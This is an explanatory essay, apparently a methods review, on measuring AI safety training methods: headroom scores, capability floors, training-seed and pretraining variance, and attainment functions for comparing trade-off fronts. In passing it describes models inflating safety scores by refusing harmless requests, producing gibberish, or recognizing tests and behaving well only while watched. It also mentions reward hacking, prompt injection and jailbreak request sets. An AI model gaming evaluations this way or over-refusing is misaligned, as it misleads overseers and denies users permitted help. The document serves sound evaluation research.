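Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents invent training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception, in small open models. Their study from Anthropic's fellows program, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ranks the methods by safety alone, subject to a capability check.

For each safety benchmark, the score is the share of the headroom that the method closes:

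share closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the headroom, the gap between the starting score and a perfect score of 1. Each kind of failure has three to five benchmarks or benchmark subsets, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of headroom closed on each. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.80 and 0.20 would give 0.40, lower than the ordinary average of 0.50. If any benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero.

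The capability check uses 300 MMLU questions on college-level knowledge, 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and 200 IFEval prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. A method is disqualified if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lies entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 questions and 70% accuracy, an interval extends about 6 points to each side, so accuracy has to drop by about 13 points before the intervals separate. Chen and colleagues put the tolerance at roughly 11 to 13 points and say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

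The reported methods used much of this tolerance. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The math score fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten. A search for the safest model isn't penalized for capability loss within the permitted limit, so the floor should permit only a loss the developer would accept. Here the floor depends on the size of the test, and a smaller test would permit a larger loss. Anyone testing for "no capability loss" needs to fix the margin in advance.

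### Whether the axes measure safety and capability

Restricting the comparison to useful levels doesn't help if the axes measure the wrong things. For example, a model that refuses everything gets the highest refusal rate on dangerous requests. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark of harmful requests. On HarmBench, the methods that a separate check rejected for refusing too much closed 80% of the headroom, while the methods it accepted closed 29%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. The most extreme rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, though the check required 58%.

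The same thing happens in unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tried RULE without the questions about other people that the model should still answer. Remaining knowledge fell from 27.7 to 19.9, which looks like better forgetting, but retention also fell from 73.7 to 23.6 as the model moved toward refusing everything.

A capability benchmark may not reveal that a model refuses harmless requests. Evaluators often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters, so a model could refuse every user and keep its score. The rate at which a model answers harmless requests therefore needs its own objective or a required minimum.

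Such a floor can change which model wins. In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents improve a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety dimensions at once, using simulated conversations that an AI judge rated. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed every check scored 21.6. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner scored 38.7. The judge rated excessive refusal from 1 to 10, and the limit was 1.005. With a limit of 1.02, a model that scored 42.8 would have passed.

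Besides refusing, a model can inflate its safety score by producing harmless gibberish, or by recognizing a test and behaving well only while it lasts. Chen and colleagues checked for both. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to related ones. One method closed 71% of the headroom on a test of prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes. It closed −12% and 2% on two related tests, but 69% on a third.

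Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. Suppose a judge rates 100 conversations from 1 for a clear refusal to 10 for complete instructions for something dangerous. Model X gets 98 ratings of 1 and two of 10, an average of 1.18. Model Y gets 80 ratings of 1 and 20 of 2, an average of 1.20. X looks slightly safer, although it gave out complete instructions twice and Y never did. Chen and colleagues use the worst rating within each conversation, which prevents averaging from hiding a severe failure within a conversation but not across conversations.

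The share of conversations rated 8 or higher could be a separate objective, but measuring it takes many tests, because a clean result on 500 requests can't rule out a rare failure. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark yet, and that others may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

Combining several safety measures into one axis hides the trade-offs among them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how harmless its answers are more broadly, then merges the three into one safety score. If all three count equally, a model that refuses everything scores 67%, because it fails completely on harmless requests but is perfect on the other two measures. A model that gets two thirds on each measure has the same score but behaves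 very differently.

Chen and colleagues' score for ten safety dimensions has a similar gap. It is the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on the dimensions that improved, multiplied by the fraction of dimensions that improved. If nine dimensions each close 30% of their headroom, the score is 27%, whether the tenth stayed the same or became much worse. They therefore also reject any model that gets significantly worse on any dimension. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, 135 of 340 models became worse at withholding help with serious harm, but nearly all these losses were too small to count as significant. The check rejected only two models across all ten dimensions.

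Conflicts among the dimensions were mild in that experiment, and 116 of the 340 models improved on all ten. But the winning model closed 54% of the headroom on sexual content and only 9% on help with serious harm. A developer worried about weapons would not learn this from the overall figure of 21.6. The main conflict was between safety as a whole and willingness to answer harmless requests, so plotting those two objectives would be more informative here than plotting safety against MMLU.

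## How far scores move between identical training runs

Scores change if the developer repeats the training and the tests, which the comparisons of fronts so far did not account for. A gap between two methods is evidence of a real difference only if it is large compared with this variation, which has five main sources.

| Source of chance | What differs in a repeat | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
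| Prompts | Another benchmark of the same kind would contain other prompts | More prompts |
| Responses | A model that picks its words partly at random answers the same prompt differently each time | More responses per prompt |
| Judge | An automated judge may change its mind about a borderline answer, and another judge may be stricter | Several judges |
| Fine-tuning seed | The fine-tuned model, even with the same method, data and base model | More fine-tuned models |
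| Pretraining run | The base model itself, since pretraining again on the same text gives a different one | More base models |

A pretraining run is the training of one base model, not a run in the sense of a whole front.

### The usual error bar

Papers that give an error bar for a rate often use the standard error,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured rate and n the number of prompts. It estimates how far the measured rate typically lies from the rate the same model would have on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. For a rate of 0.78 on 440 prompts, it is √(0.78 × 0.22/440) = 0.020, or about 2 points. A 95% interval extends about 4 points to each side.

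With one response per prompt, this figure covers both the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance between responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a model always complies with 60% of prompts and complies with the other 40% in 45% of attempts, so its average rate is 0.78. The total variance is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172, of which 0.073 is between prompts and 0.099 is between responses to the same prompt. With one response to each of 440 prompts, the standard error is 2.0 points. Ten responses per prompt divide the response variance by ten, which lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. More responses can't lower it below 1.3 points, because the 440 prompts are themselves a sample.

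Testing two models on the same prompts also helps, since a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis ignores this correlation. According to Wang, 2 to 4 points are enough for a typical pair if researchers compare the models problem by problem and average over many answers.

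The formula describes one finished model, and training again with a new seed produces another model with its own p. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of 1,000 questions. The researchers put the usual sampling error at ±3.4 points, but it can't explain this spread, because all three models answered the same questions and always chose the most probable next word. Before this experiment, the team had built five more training sets to improve the score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of these three scores.

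The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with this much noise, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. But three models give only a rough estimate of the noise. The low score may also reflect an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation between runs, since that model skipped the requested answer format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

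### Measuring the same model again

Automated judges add some noise, but it can be less than the noise from sampling responses. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a fixed panel of three judge models and reports that the responses contribute 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the judging. It therefore uses its budget to sample more responses.

A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient, which neither repeated measurements nor more prompts will fix. One remedy is to rotate through several judges, which in *CyclicJudge* (2026) reduced the variance of benchmark scores by 27–40% compared with picking a judge at random, for the same number of judgments. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how the result changes under other scoring methods and sampling temperatures.

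A judge's error cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both methods equally. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) steer a model's first words toward those of a safer model, and count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". The search found refusals in 94% of answers to a set of harmful requests with one safer model, but in 7% with another, because that model declines in different words. A judge model rated at least 98% of the answers harmless in both cases.

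In the same work, the base model Llama-3.1-8B, with no further training, refused 11.0% of 855 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in one evaluation and 15.1% in another. Chawla and colleagues attribute the gap to separate sampling. But the gap is about 2.5 times the standard error for two independent sets of requests, and the true standard error is smaller because both evaluations used the same requests. On a second test of excessive refusal, their own method scored 40.0% in one evaluation and 24.4% in the other at the same settings, so something besides sampling probably changed.

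This affects how much the method appears to increase refusals of harmless requests. The refusal rate rose by 11.3 points in one evaluation, from 11.0% to 22.3%, and by 5.1 points in the other, from 15.1% to 20.2%. A baseline score from an earlier evaluation, even of the identical model, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring both methods together.

### Fine-tuning again with a new seed

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably researchers can measure this damage, including how much it varies with the seed. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave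 100 checkpoints. They got another 50 by fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the questions in the two datasets. Each checkpoint answered 440 unsafe requests, and its harmfulness score is the share it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning on either original dataset substantially raised the average harmfulness of both models. Training the Llama model on its own answers raised it far less, which suggests that the new content is the main cause. The size of the increase varied with the seed. The Llama model after four passes through Dolly varied most, with scores from 0.73 to 0.82 over five seeds. This was the widest range among 40 combinations of model, dataset, number of passes and temperature, so the typical spread was smaller. If scores are normally distributed, a 9-point range over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, twice the standard error of 2 points calculated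 above.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found the opposite.

Capability scores can vary far less than this or far more. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points for spotting duplicate questions, but 12 to 18 points on three other tasks. On the least stable of those three, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 70%. Guessing would score about 50%, so some of the five models probably learned almost nothing. Scores tended to vary more on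 tasks with small training sets, but the relationship was weak.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across three training runs of a model for competition math. Re-evaluating the same checkpoint with new sampling seeds changed its scores by 0.2 to 1.2 points, even though each score averages 32 answers per problem. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread for their own method and benchmark rather than rely on a noise estimate from another paper.

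### Starting from another base model

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining run as well. They started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, made from 25 data recipes (choices of pretraining text) with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They gave every base model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models. Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests designed to get past its safeguards, and a judge model labeled which responses were refusals.

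The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' mean non-refusal rates (95% interval 12–70%), the base model within a recipe for 32% (16–59%), and the safety-training seed for 19% (11–37%). These intervals are wide, and the split also varied with the judge and the type of request. With a second judge, the base model accounted for 49% and the recipe for 23%. On harmless requests, the base model accounted for 72%.

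The standard deviation due to the recipe was 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the base model and 2.1 for the safety-training seed. Response sampling added only 0.15 points because each model gave over 60,000 responses. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the recipe with the higher six-model average scored lower in 23% of cases. These figures use the judge's labels, and the judge missed many refusals. Correcting for this lowered the mean non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%.

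Fine-tuning one base model several times can average out the 2.1 points of variation from the seed, but not the 2.7 points from the base model. If both methods start from the same base model, anything that makes that model easy to keep safe helps both, so its effect largely cancels in the difference between their scores. It doesn't cancel if the scores come from different base models.

One method may also suit a particular base model better than the other does. Chang and colleagues did not compare training methods, so their variance split doesn't show how large this effect is. An experiment with one base model can't show this either. It can show that a method is better for that model, but a claim about models in general needs several base models.

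Fixing the pretraining seed doesn't remove this source of chance. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, then applied the same safety training. They compared models by how often each one failed to refuse each request. The correlation was 0.98 between models trained from the same base model, 0.81 between models from different pretraining seeds, and only 0.84 between models from repeats of the same seed. Repeats differ because parallel processors don't always carry out a calculation the same way, and tiny differences grow over a long training run.

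Other behavior also depends heavily on the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data, with three seeds each, and tested them for 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

### Adding up the components

If the sources are independent, their variances add up. Suppose researchers test a method on B base models, with S fine-tuning seeds for each, and every model gives K responses to each of the same N prompts. The variance of the method's mean score is then

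σ²(base)/B + σ²(seed)/(B·S) + σ²(prompt)/N + σ²(response)/(B·S·N·K).

Training more models doesn't reduce the prompt term, because all models answer the same prompts. The formula leaves out interactions, such as prompts that are hard for only one base model. It also leaves out a judge's consistent error, which increasing any of these numbers doesn't reduce.

The next table combines the standard deviations from Chang and colleagues (2.7 points for the base model and 2.1 for the seed) with the prompt and response variances from the earlier example of a model that complies with 78% of requests.

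| Design | Models trained | Responses | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model, one seed, 440 prompts | 1 | 440 | 4.0 |
| The same with ten responses per prompt | 1 | 4,400 | 3.7 |
| The same with 4,400 prompts and one response each | 1 | 4,400 | 3.5 |
| One base model, four seeds, 440 prompts | 4 | 1,760 | 3.3 |
| Four base models, one seed each, 440 prompts | 4 | 1,760 | 2.3 |

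In this example, testing one model ten times as much helps less than training four models. Using four base models helps most because each one is also fine-tuned with a new seed, so both terms shrink.

When two methods share a base model and prompts, the base and prompt terms cancel in the best case. The variance of the difference is then twice the sum of the seed and response terms. With one seed per method, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. Ten responses per prompt lower it to 3.0, and four seeds with one response per prompt lower it to 1.8. Two seeds of the same method could therefore easily differ by as much as a 3-point lead between single models of two methods. A formal test must therefore treat runs, rather than prompts, as its units.

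Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh one result from each of five models against five repeats with one model. According to the formula, five repeats are better for a claim about that one model, and five models are better for a claim about models in general.

Researchers can use a small pilot to estimate the variance due to the seed. They train several models at the same knob setting with different seeds, calculate the variance of the scores, and subtract the part due to response sampling. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and response sampling alone would give 1.5, the seed accounts for √(3² − 1.5²) ≈ 2.6 points. Sampling more responses per prompt would then reduce the spread only slightly.

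### Errors that move both axes

Both scores of a plotted point come from the same model, so chance in training can move them together. Chang and colleagues list 12 models from one data recipe, with four safety-training seeds for each of three base models. The most cautious model failed to refuse 22.1% of plainly harmful requests and answered 56.6% of harmless ones. The least cautious failed to refuse 29.5% and answered 74.1%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rates is 0.99.

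In a plot of refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones, nine of the 12 models are undominated and form what looks like a trade-off curve, even though the models differ only in their seeds. If a researcher had trained each model with a different penalty weight, the plot could have looked much the same, and the weight would have seemed to cause the trade-off.

Separate error bars on the two axes don't show that models scoring higher on one axis tend to score lower on the other. Among the 12 models, the standard deviation is 2.3 points for refusals of harmful requests and 5.3 for answers to harmless ones. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, but it is only 1.5 because gains on one axis partly offset losses on the other. In these runs, chance mostly moves a model along the trade-off curve, and much less above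 or below it. A retrained model may therefore miss a safety floor that the original met, even though the method's curve has hardly moved.

With other objectives, the errors may go in the same direction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low-scoring model was worse at both logic and following the requested format, and a failed training run could similarly lower both safety and capability. Researchers can tell which pattern they have only if they measure both objectives on every trained model and keep each pair of scores together.

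## Attainment functions: describing many fronts from repeated runs

If a researcher repeats a full sweep of the knob with several training seeds, each sweep produces a front, and a claim about the method has to describe all the fronts together. Each front is a set of points, and the sets may differ in size, so a mean and a standard deviation are not enough to summarize them, though they would be if each run produced a single score.

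Suppose a method F has produced three fronts, each from its own run, with safety first and capability second in each pair:

Run 1 = {(0.80, 0.66), (0.95, 0.50)}

Run 2 = {(0.76, 0.65), (0.92, 0.55)}

Run 3 = {(0.84, 0.62), (0.90, 0.48)}

### Why a mean front does not work

Averaging the models that share a knob setting can mislead readers who take the average as the typical result, because it may be a point that no run reached. The three models at the weaker setting average (0.80, 0.643), and the three at the stronger setting average (0.923, 0.51). No run has a model with at least 92.3% safety and 51% capability. Run 1 misses the capability level, run 2 narrowly misses the safety level, and run 3 misses both.

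In *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function*, Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001) point out that a mean can even lie where no outcome is possible. If the true trade-off curve dips below the straight line between its ends, the average of two points on it lies above the curve.

They also reject a standard average for random sets, the Aumann mean. To estimate it, one takes every combination of one point from each front and averages the points in each combination. Runs 1 and 2 give four such averages. One of them, (0.86, 0.605), dominates another, (0.855, 0.575), and no model in either run is as good as either of these two points. The number of averages also grows quickly, up to 1,024 for ten runs with two models each.

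A median front isn't available either, because a median requires an order. Each of F's three fronts is incomparable with the other two.

### Counting the runs that attain a goal

The attainment function replaces averages of points with averages of yes-or-no answers. A goal is a pair of levels, one for safety and one for capability, and a run attains it if at least one of its models reaches both. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, proposed describing a method by how often it attains each goal. Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues later gave the formal definition:

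α(z) = probability that a run has at least one model as good as the goal z on every objective.

Nobody knows this probability exactly, so researchers estimate it with the empirical attainment function, which is the fraction of observed runs that attain the goal:

αₙ(z) = (number of the n runs that attain z) / n.

| Goal (safety, capability) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
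| (0.75, 0.62) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| (0.80, 0.60) | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| (0.90, 0.50) | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| (0.92, 0.55) | No | Yes | No | 1/3 |

The attainment function generalizes the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at or below a given value. Because higher is better here, the attainment function uses "at or above" instead. If every run produces only one model, α(z) is the probability that the model's safety and capability both reach the levels in z. If runs produce several models, α(z) is the probability that at least one model in a run reaches both levels. Researchers can therefore compare a method that has no trade-off setting to vary, and so produces one model per run, with a method that produces twenty.

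A run can miss a goal because its models are poor, because the sweep left a gap near the goal, or because the front doesn't extend far enough. The attainment function doesn't distinguish these causes, so a low value near a gap may be due more to the choice of knob settings than to the training method.

Unlike hypervolume, the attainment function needs no reference point and doesn't depend on the scale of the axes.

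With few runs, though, the estimates are very rough, because the sample size is the number of runs, not the hundreds of prompts behind a benchmark score. If two of three runs attain a goal, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability extends from 9% to 99%. If all three attain it, the interval still extends down to 29%. Even with 20 runs, the standard error is 11 percentage points when the probability is near one half.

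### Attainment surfaces

A table can hold only a few goals, so Fonseca and Fleming drew boundaries separating the goals a method attains more often from those it attains less often. For a single run, the boundary is the staircase-shaped edge of the region that the run's front dominates. They chose a staircase over a smooth line through the points partly because the true curve may not be smooth.

For several runs, the k% attainment surface is the outer boundary of the goals that at least k% of the runs attain. With two objectives, we can find its height at a given safety level by taking the capability of the most capable model in each run that is at least that safe, sorting these values, and picking the highest one that at least k% of the runs reach. At a safety of 0.84, F's three runs give 0.50, 0.55 and 0.62. Two of the three runs reach 0.55 and only one reaches 0.62, so the 50% surface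 passes through (0.84, 0.55). Repeating this at every safety level gives the whole surface.

| Surface | Runs that must attain the goal | Outer corners |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 of 3 | (0.80, 0.66), (0.84, 0.62), (0.92, 0.55), (0.95, 0.50) |
| 50% | 2 of 3 | (0.76, 0.65), (0.80, 0.62), (0.84, 0.55), (0.92, 0.50) |
| 75% | 3 of 3 | (0.76, 0.62), (0.80, 0.55), (0.84, 0.50), (0.90, 0.48) |

The 25% surface is optimistic, since only a quarter of the runs have to attain its goals. The 50% surface gives the median result at each safety floor. A wide gap between the 25% and 75% surfaces means the outcome depends heavily on the seed. Fonseca and Fleming compare such a plot to a box plot. They ran two genetic algorithms 21 times each on a control-engineering problem and drew the 25%, 50% and 75% surfaces, along with the best and worst ones. The 50% surfaces suggested that the second algorithm got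 better results more often at one end of the trade-off, with no clear difference elsewhere.

The best surface encloses every goal that at least one run attains, and the worst encloses only the goals that all runs attain, so both shift as the number of runs grows. A goal that a method attains 90% of the time has a 59% chance of lying within the worst surface after five runs, but only a 12% chance after 20. *Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete, 2010) therefore treats the 25% and 75% surfaces as more robust indicators of variability than the best and worst.

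With three runs, the 25% and 75% surfaces are the same as the best and worst ones, because the only possible fractions are thirds. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, makes the same point about any small number of runs. The paper's example code rounds down when it converts a percentage to a number of runs, which hardly matters for its 50 runs. But with five runs, its "50%" line would enclose goals that only two runs attain. An author with few runs should label each surface with the count, such as "3 of 5 runs".

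A corner of a surface may not match the scores of any one model. The corner at (0.80, 0.62), for example, combines safety from run 1 with capability from run 3. The 50% surface is also not a typical front, because no run attains all of it. Run 1 misses the corner at (0.84, 0.55), run 2 misses (0.80, 0.62), and run 3 misses (0.76, 0.65). Fonseca and Fleming considered this perhaps the main limitation of their results, since the probabilities apply to each goal separately.

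### Goals that one run has to attain together

Suppose a developer wants two models from the same sweep. One is for general use and needs 80% safety with 60% capability, and the other is for children and needs 90% safety with 50% capability. Two thirds of F's runs attain each goal, but that doesn't show how often a single run attains both.

The second-order attainment function gives this probability for any pair of goals:

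α₂(z₁, z₂) = probability that a run attains both z₁ and z₂.

Only run 1 attains both of the developer's goals, so the estimated probability of attaining both is 1/3. If runs attained the two goals independently, the probability would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The difference, 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9, is the covariance. A negative covariance means that runs that attain one goal tend to miss the other. This one isn't evidence of that pattern, because when two of three runs attain each goal, the fraction attaining both can only be 1/3 or 2/3. Estimating dependence takes many more runs than estimating how often a method attains a single goal.

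Language-model training may well produce such dependence. If changing the seed shifts models along the trade-off curve, as it did in the experiment with 12 models from one data recipe, the covariance between the two ends would be negative. If some seeds make training fail, the covariance would be positive.

Two methods can have identical first-order attainment functions and still differ in how often they attain two goals in the same run. Suppose half of one method's runs produce the front {(0.80, 0.60), (0.90, 0.50)}, and the other half produce a single model at (0.80, 0.50). Half of another method's runs produce only (0.80, 0.60), and the other half only (0.90, 0.50). Both methods attain any single goal equally often, but the first attains the developer's two goals together in half of its runs, and the second never does.

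Fonseca, who co-developed the first-order function, and two colleagues applied the second-order one in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function* (2005). Five years later, López-Ibáñez and colleagues knew of no other practical study that used it. Versions for three or more goals also exist. In *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (2011), Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca write that fully describing a method's fronts requires as many goals at once as the largest front has points. These versions are so hard to compute that they knew of no practical use of them.

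### What pooling the seeds does

A common shortcut is to put the models from all seeds into one set and plot the front of that set. The result is the best attainment surface, which encloses every goal that any run attained. If a single run attains a goal with probability p, and the seeds are independent, the pooled front of n seeds attains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Single run | 3 seeds pooled | 5 seeds pooled | 10 seeds pooled |
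|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 33% | 70% | 87% | 98% |
| 67% | 96% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

If a third of runs attain a goal, the pooled front of five seeds will therefore attain it 87% of the time. Someone who trains with the method once would still miss it two times out of three. If two methods are equally good but one has ten seeds and the other has three, the one with ten will usually appear better.

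Pooling is legitimate when it is part of the method. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) uses a language model to write sets of solutions to optimization problems. The first tokens affect all later solutions, so a single pass may miss parts of the front. The method therefore merges the output of several passes. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026), a software package for fitting model parameters, likewise merges ten parallel searches, which gives a denser front than a single search.

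Users of such a method get the pooled front because they carry out all the passes themselves, so in a comparison, one run of the method consists of all its passes. Similarly, a developer who plans to train with five seeds and keep the best models can use a front pooled from five seeds, but has to count the compute for all five sweeps. To measure how much such pooled fronts vary, the developer would need several independent groups of five seeds.

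### Overlaid fronts and averaged curves

Authors can also plot the points of all seeds together, with a different symbol for each seed. Fonseca and Fleming object that such a plot shows roughly how good individual points are but largely hides how each run's points are spread along the trade-off. Drawing each run's staircase shows this spread, but the plot becomes unreadable with many runs. López-Ibáñez and colleagues note that many authors respond by showing one "representative" run, which they often choose arbitrarily.

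To average their five curves, Zehavi and colleagues interpolated each one onto a common grid, which covers only the range of forgetting that all five seeds share.

Interpolation assumes that models exist between the measured points. This is reasonable for the method of Zehavi and colleagues because its intervention strength can take any value. It is a stronger assumption when each point requires a separate training run and the points are far apart.

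For F, the assumption changes the result considerably. Together, the three runs cover safety levels from 0.76 to 0.95, but they overlap only from 0.84 to 0.90. At a safety of 0.87, straight lines between the models of each run give capabilities of 0.585, 0.581 and 0.55, so the averaged curve passes through 0.57. No run has a model that attains (0.87, 0.57). Among models with a safety of at least 0.87, the best capability is 0.50 in run 1, 0.55 in run 2 and 0.48 in run 3.

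If the developer is willing to mix two models, the points on those lines become available. Each run then attains every goal on or below its own lines, and the attainment function can count those goals as attained. The developer would have to allow mixing for the rival method too.

Restricting the averaged curve to the range that all runs share can also hide failures. If one of five runs never gets above 85% safety, the averaged curve ends there, even if the other four reach 95%. The plot then doesn't show that one run fell short or that four went further. The attainment function does, because its value is 4/5 at the goals that only those four runs attain.

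### Where two methods differ

A reader can compare two methods by drawing both sets of attainment surfaces in one plot, but then has to judge the differences from crossing lines. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between the two attainment functions directly. At each goal, they subtract the fraction of one method's runs that attain it from the fraction of the other's. Suppose a method G has these three runs:

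Run 1 = {(0.78, 0.68), (0.88, 0.56)}

Run 2 = {(0.82, 0.64), (0.86, 0.60)}

Run 3 = {(0.80, 0.67), (0.90, 0.52)}

| Goal | F | G | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.78, 0.67) | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 in favor of G |
| (0.76, 0.66) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 in favor of G |
| (0.80, 0.60) | 2/3 | 2/3 | None |
| (0.90, 0.50) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 in favor of F |
| (0.92, 0.55) | 1/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 in favor of F |

G is ahead at the capable end and F at the safe end. A difference of 1/3 amounts to a single run, so the table describes these six runs but is weak evidence about the methods. The largest difference over all goals can also be used in a significance test.

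The full plot has two panels. One shades the goals that the first method attains more often, and the other shades those that the second attains more often. Darker shades mark larger differences. Both panels also show two boundary lines. No run of either method attains the goals beyond one line, and every run of both methods attains the goals within the other, so the methods' attainment rates can differ only between the lines.

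In one example, López-Ibáñez and colleagues compare two algorithms, with 25 runs of each, in a plot that hides differences of 20 percentage points or less. The second algorithm is ahead at both ends of the trade-off, and the first is slightly ahead in the middle. They conclude that the second is preferable, although most of the individual fronts are incomparable. That conclusion suits a user who may need any part of the trade-off. Someone who needs only the middle would prefer the first algorithm. The plot is useful to both because it shows where each algorithm is ahead.

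An attainment function describes results on one problem, and López-Ibáñez and colleagues knew of no way to summarize attainment functions across several problems. A comparison of training methods therefore needs a separate plot for each pair of benchmarks.

### The link to average hypervolume

The average hypervolume over runs, which some papers report, is a summary of the attainment function. Since a run's hypervolume is the area of the goals it attains, averaging over runs counts each goal in proportion to how often the method attains it. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca proved that

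expected hypervolume = ∫ α(z) dz,

where the integral covers all goals that are better than the reference point on both objectives.

For example, from the reference point (0.50, 0.45), the three runs of F have hypervolumes of 0.0705, 0.0680 and 0.0596, which average 0.0660. The areas within the 25%, 50% and 75% surfaces are 0.0793, 0.0668 and 0.0520, which also average 0.0660. The averages agree because a goal that k runs attain lies within k of the three surfaces. The area within the 25% surface is also the hypervolume of the pooled front, and it is 20% above the average and larger than the hypervolume of any single run.

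López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) give a short proof for a finite number of runs in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*. They add that someone who needs only the average area can compute the area for each run and average the results, without building the attainment function. Their two axes are solution quality and the time needed to reach it, so the goals have the form "this quality within this many steps". The same axes would suit a comparison of how quickly two training methods reach a given level of safety.

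If a developer is equally likely to need any goal between the reference point and (1, 1), dividing the average hypervolume by the area of that region, 0.275, gives the probability that a new run attains the developer's goal. These runs give estimates of 24% for F and 26% for G. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca prove the same relation for a weighted hypervolume, which applies when some goals are more likely than others.

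G's average hypervolume is 0.0717, which is 0.0057 higher than F's. This gap equals the total of the differences between the attainment functions, with those in favor of F counted as negative. G's lead at the capable end outweighs F's lead at the safe end. But the averages don't show that a developer who needs at least 90% safety gets a usable model from every run of F and from only one run of G.

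Average hypervolume also doesn't show how goals depend on each other. The two methods with identical attainment functions in the earlier example both average 0.0325. The first method's hypervolume is 0.050 in its good runs and 0.015 in its bad ones, while the second's alternates between 0.045 and 0.020. The spread of hypervolume across runs therefore adds information that the first-order attainment function lacks.

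### A use with language models

None of the six alignment comparisons in the first section used attainment functions, but there is an example in work on efficient language models. *HW-GPT-Bench* (Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for algorithms that search for good model designs by varying features such as the number of layers. The designs belong to the GPT-2 family and have up to 1.55 billion parameters. The two-objective tests pair perplexity with a hardware measure, such as the energy or time a design needs on a particular device.

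Sukthanker and colleagues ran each search algorithm four times, with a simulated budget of 16 hours per run, and combined the fronts with the empirical attainment function. Local search, which tries small changes to the best designs found so far, and the genetic algorithm NSGA-II generally found better trade-offs than the other algorithms. Random search varied more from run to run. With four runs, the 25% surface is again the best of all runs, so the plots give only a rough idea of the variability.

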